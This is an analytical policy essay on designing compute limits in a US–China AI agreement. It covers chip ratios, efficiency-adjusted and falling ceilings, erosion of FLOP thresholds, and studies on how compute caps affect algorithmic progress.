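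Moolenaar would rely on a yearly assessment by American intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that these agencies are not set up for commercial intelligence, and that one wrong figure would distort licensing for a year. The effects would last longer, because chips stay in use for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, and suggest a stricter one if the government worries more about underestimating China than about losing sales. The current rule lets a company sell China up to half as many H200s as it sells at home, which they think is probably too generous.

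The ratio takes no account of training methods, so a limit of 10% would miss efficiency gains from improving them. In December, Moolenaar argued in a second letter that total computing power, not "theoretical per-chip efficiency", would continue to drive progress (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He was comparing Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's. But in January 2026, according to MeriTalk, he wrote that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek tune its algorithms, software and hardware together, and that this had raised DeepSeek's training efficiency and weakened the effect of the export controls.

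If Chinese labs are 1.4 to 3.2 times as efficient as American ones, a tenfold American lead in chips is only a 3.1- to 7.1-fold lead in effective compute. The Commerce Department would have to hold China to about 3% of the American chip total to guarantee a tenfold lead in effective compute if Chinese labs are 3.2 times as efficient.

A ratio also sets no upper limit, which is a weakness in an agreement on dangerous systems. If the United States doubles its stock, the ratio allows China to double its own, and both countries' breakout times then halve. Negotiators would need to combine the ratio with a maximum for at least one country.

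### Why adjusting for efficiency rewards secrecy

A ceiling adjusted for efficiency would give both countries the same breakout time if inspectors estimated efficiency correctly. Suppose each country may keep 80,000 chips divided by its estimated efficiency relative to a reference method. A country that is twice as efficient would get 40,000 chips if it disclosed its methods and 80,000 if it hid them. Hiding them would double the chips it has for ordinary uses and cut its breakout time from 12 months to six.

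In response to this incentive, labs could easily stop publishing, delay the release of their most efficient models, or show inspectors an older training method. Chinese labs publish more, so they would have the most to withhold at first, while inspectors might underestimate American labs' efficiency from the start because those labs already publish less.

Negotiators could try to discourage secrecy by assuming high efficiency for any country that withheld evidence. But a country could still hand over its second-best code and claim the extra chips allowed for lower efficiency. Full publication would work better, because each country could then use the other's methods and little difference in efficiency would remain to adjust for.

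Negotiators could avoid estimating each country's efficiency separately by using a common safety margin that treats both as having the highest plausible efficiency. If that maximum were 3.2 times the reference method's efficiency, each country could keep 25,000 chips and would still need at least a year. Neither would gain chips by appearing inefficient, but both would give up many chips that might have been harmless.

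### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits individual training runs rather than a country's total number of chips. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. Countries may keep their chips and add more, as long as inspectors monitor them.

As methods improve, a run of the permitted size produces a better model. The time until it matches a larger run with today's methods is:

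years = log(larger run ÷ permitted run) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The table applies this to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain. The lowest rate is a third of that pace on a logarithmic scale, which is MIRI's guess at how fast progress would be without the 500 most important researchers.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Matches 10²⁵ FLOP today | Matches 10²⁶ FLOP today |
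|---|---|---|
| 1.44-fold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

If compute efficiency triples each year, then in a little over two years a country could train a base model about as good as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's while staying within the limit.

The lower threshold weakens just as fast. After 4.2 years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would achieve what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does now. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴ when training in eight bits at 50% utilisation. In 4.2 years, the same cluster could therefore achieve in about a week what would take it two years today.

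To prevent this, the agreement would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters by two-thirds every year. After two and a half years, the limit would have fallen from 16 H100s to one. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and consider it morally undesirable to try.

The draft's main answer is its restrictions on research. Its list of approved methods also bars developers from using a new discovery in monitored runs, but the list doesn't cover runs below 10²² FLOP, where the research restrictions are the only safeguard.

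Emergency cuts to the draft's limits expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep them. If either country's labs had secretly found a better method, its government could refuse to extend the cuts meant to contain that method.

Removing the chips altogether would be more robust. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips for permitted uses, because they expect monitoring to work and aren't convinced that the longer breakout time is worth the cost.

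### Whether a ceiling slows the search for better methods

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a compute ceiling might slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) finds little reason to expect a large effect. The paper catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run on text, that developers used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

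A cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods, as would a cap of eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

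Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with an economic model. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The evaluation group METR found that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, time horizon depends on effective training compute, and methods improve according to:

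dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is compute efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Halving the growth of experimental compute would therefore halve the growth of efficiency. If growth in training compute also halved, time horizons would grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

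In this model, a ceiling that froze experimental compute would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose methods were improving threefold a year before the freeze. The next tenfold gain would then take about eight years instead of two if β is 1, and about four if β is 0.5. A fixed limit would therefore stay effective for longer, but negotiators would still have to lower it eventually.

#### Where the two studies disagree

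The disagreement is about what limits research. Barnett looks at the compute behind individual ideas that succeeded, which leaves out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed whether an idea worked in large models. A lab under a strict cap might find a method with little compute but be unable to confirm that it works at scale. The catalogue also weights every innovation equally and omits post-training and the private methods of closed labs.

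Whitfill and colleagues include all experiments, but their main model assumes that only compute limits progress. This rules out better researchers, or AI systems doing research, speeding up progress without more chips. When they add research labour to the model, slower growth in compute matters less as long as research labour keeps growing.

They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods stayed nearly the same. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. This supports their assumption about training compute, but it doesn't test whether more experiments produce better methods.

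Barnett gives stronger evidence that many ideas take little compute to discover, but the amount needed is rising. The FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial training would take 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers could adapt by running smaller experiments and looking for methods that need little compute. Such methods would be especially useful to a secret project.

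A ceiling's effect also depends on what it limits. A limit on individual runs leaves most small experiments untouched. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the draft's lower threshold, so only the research restrictions could have stopped them. A limit on a country's total chips would constrain all its experiments at once, which is closer to the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues model. One commenter on Plan A guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing could gain 15 to 30 years even if research continued, which is far more optimistic than Barnett's results suggest.

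### Letting chips grow while restricting methods

Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, lets countries add chips but restricts better methods. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, an AI Futures researcher confirms that the plan adds chips deliberately because, unlike methods, they don't leak to secret projects.

Extra chips also let developers choose safer designs that need more compute. For example, they could run a very large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one whose reasoning humans can't follow. Because the plan makes research public, both countries would have similar methods, so chip counts would better indicate their relative strength.

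Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this makes a collapse of the agreement much more dangerous. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI systems about five times as fast at improving their successors. AI progress that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

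Forbidden techniques would accumulate as well, because companies would publish new techniques and an international body would ban those it judged too dangerous. A country that left the agreement could adopt all the banned techniques at once. In the breakout formula, their efficiency gains multiply the effect of the extra chips. A hundred times as many chips would cut a year-long training run to under four days, and a method five times as efficient would cut that to about 18 hours. A real run would take longer because chips can't share the work perfectly, but other countries would still have little time to respond.

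Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in use by 2040 and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. Each would also keep a reserve in cold storage in proportion to its holdings before the deal, 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If the agreement broke down and both sides destroyed the exposed data centres, the ratio would return to ten to one. Forethought doubts that governments would do this, because it would destroy a large part of their own economies. If they did not, China would keep its larger share as well as the published methods.

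Forethought leans towards starting with the reverse, freezing the number of chips and letting capabilities grow slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. The AI Futures researcher concedes that a version of Plan A that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce.

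But freezing chips would make the efficiency problem worst for inspectors. The number of chips they count would stay the same while efficiency, which they can't measure, kept improving, and new methods would leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only in large runs and designing software to run badly on other chips. These measures could slow the leaks, but Chinese developers are skilled at adapting methods to weaker hardware, which is a reason not to rely on them. Plan A avoids much of this problem only if its restrictions on methods work.

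### Ceilings that fall over time

A limit could fall automatically to offset better methods. If efficiency triples each year, the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three. Neither government could veto a cut, because they would have agreed to the whole schedule at the start.

The schedule would be only as good as the assumed rate. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a run at the permitted limit after three years would be equivalent to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at today's efficiency, eight times the original limit. If it rose only 1.57-fold a year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, the limit would be seven times stricter than necessary. A schedule also can't account in advance for a sudden discovery such as the transformer.

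Applying the same schedule to chip holdings would be much more expensive. China would have to cut its 2 million H100-equivalents to about 74,000 in three years, and the United States would have to cut its stock by the same 96%. Companies would lose most of the chips they use to serve customers. A country considering leaving the agreement would also have a reason to leave early, while it still had its chips.

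Regulators could instead lower the limit when tests show that permitted models have become more capable. The EU's AI Act sets a precedent by letting the European Commission change its compute thresholds to reflect better algorithms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds as a first filter to find models that need closer examination, and expects the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. That approach suits a regulator who can correct a mistake later, but an agreement meant to prevent a single catastrophic system has less room for error.

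MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the main objection to relying on tests, which is that inspectors can measure a model's capabilities only after it has been trained, when it may be too late. A FLOP limit applies before training begins. Tests would also give labs the same reason for secrecy as an adjusted ceiling would. A lab that expected a strong result to lower its limit could train its test models with older methods and save its better methods for later.

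Negotiators could lower the limits on a schedule and use tests only to lower them faster. Both governments would have to agree to slow the schedule, but either could demand an immediate cut if a test showed unexpected progress. A lab could still avoid a faster cut by hiding a better method, but it couldn't get a higher limit than the schedule allowed. Either government could also exaggerate a test result to hold back the other's labs, so both countries would need to be able to repeat the tests.
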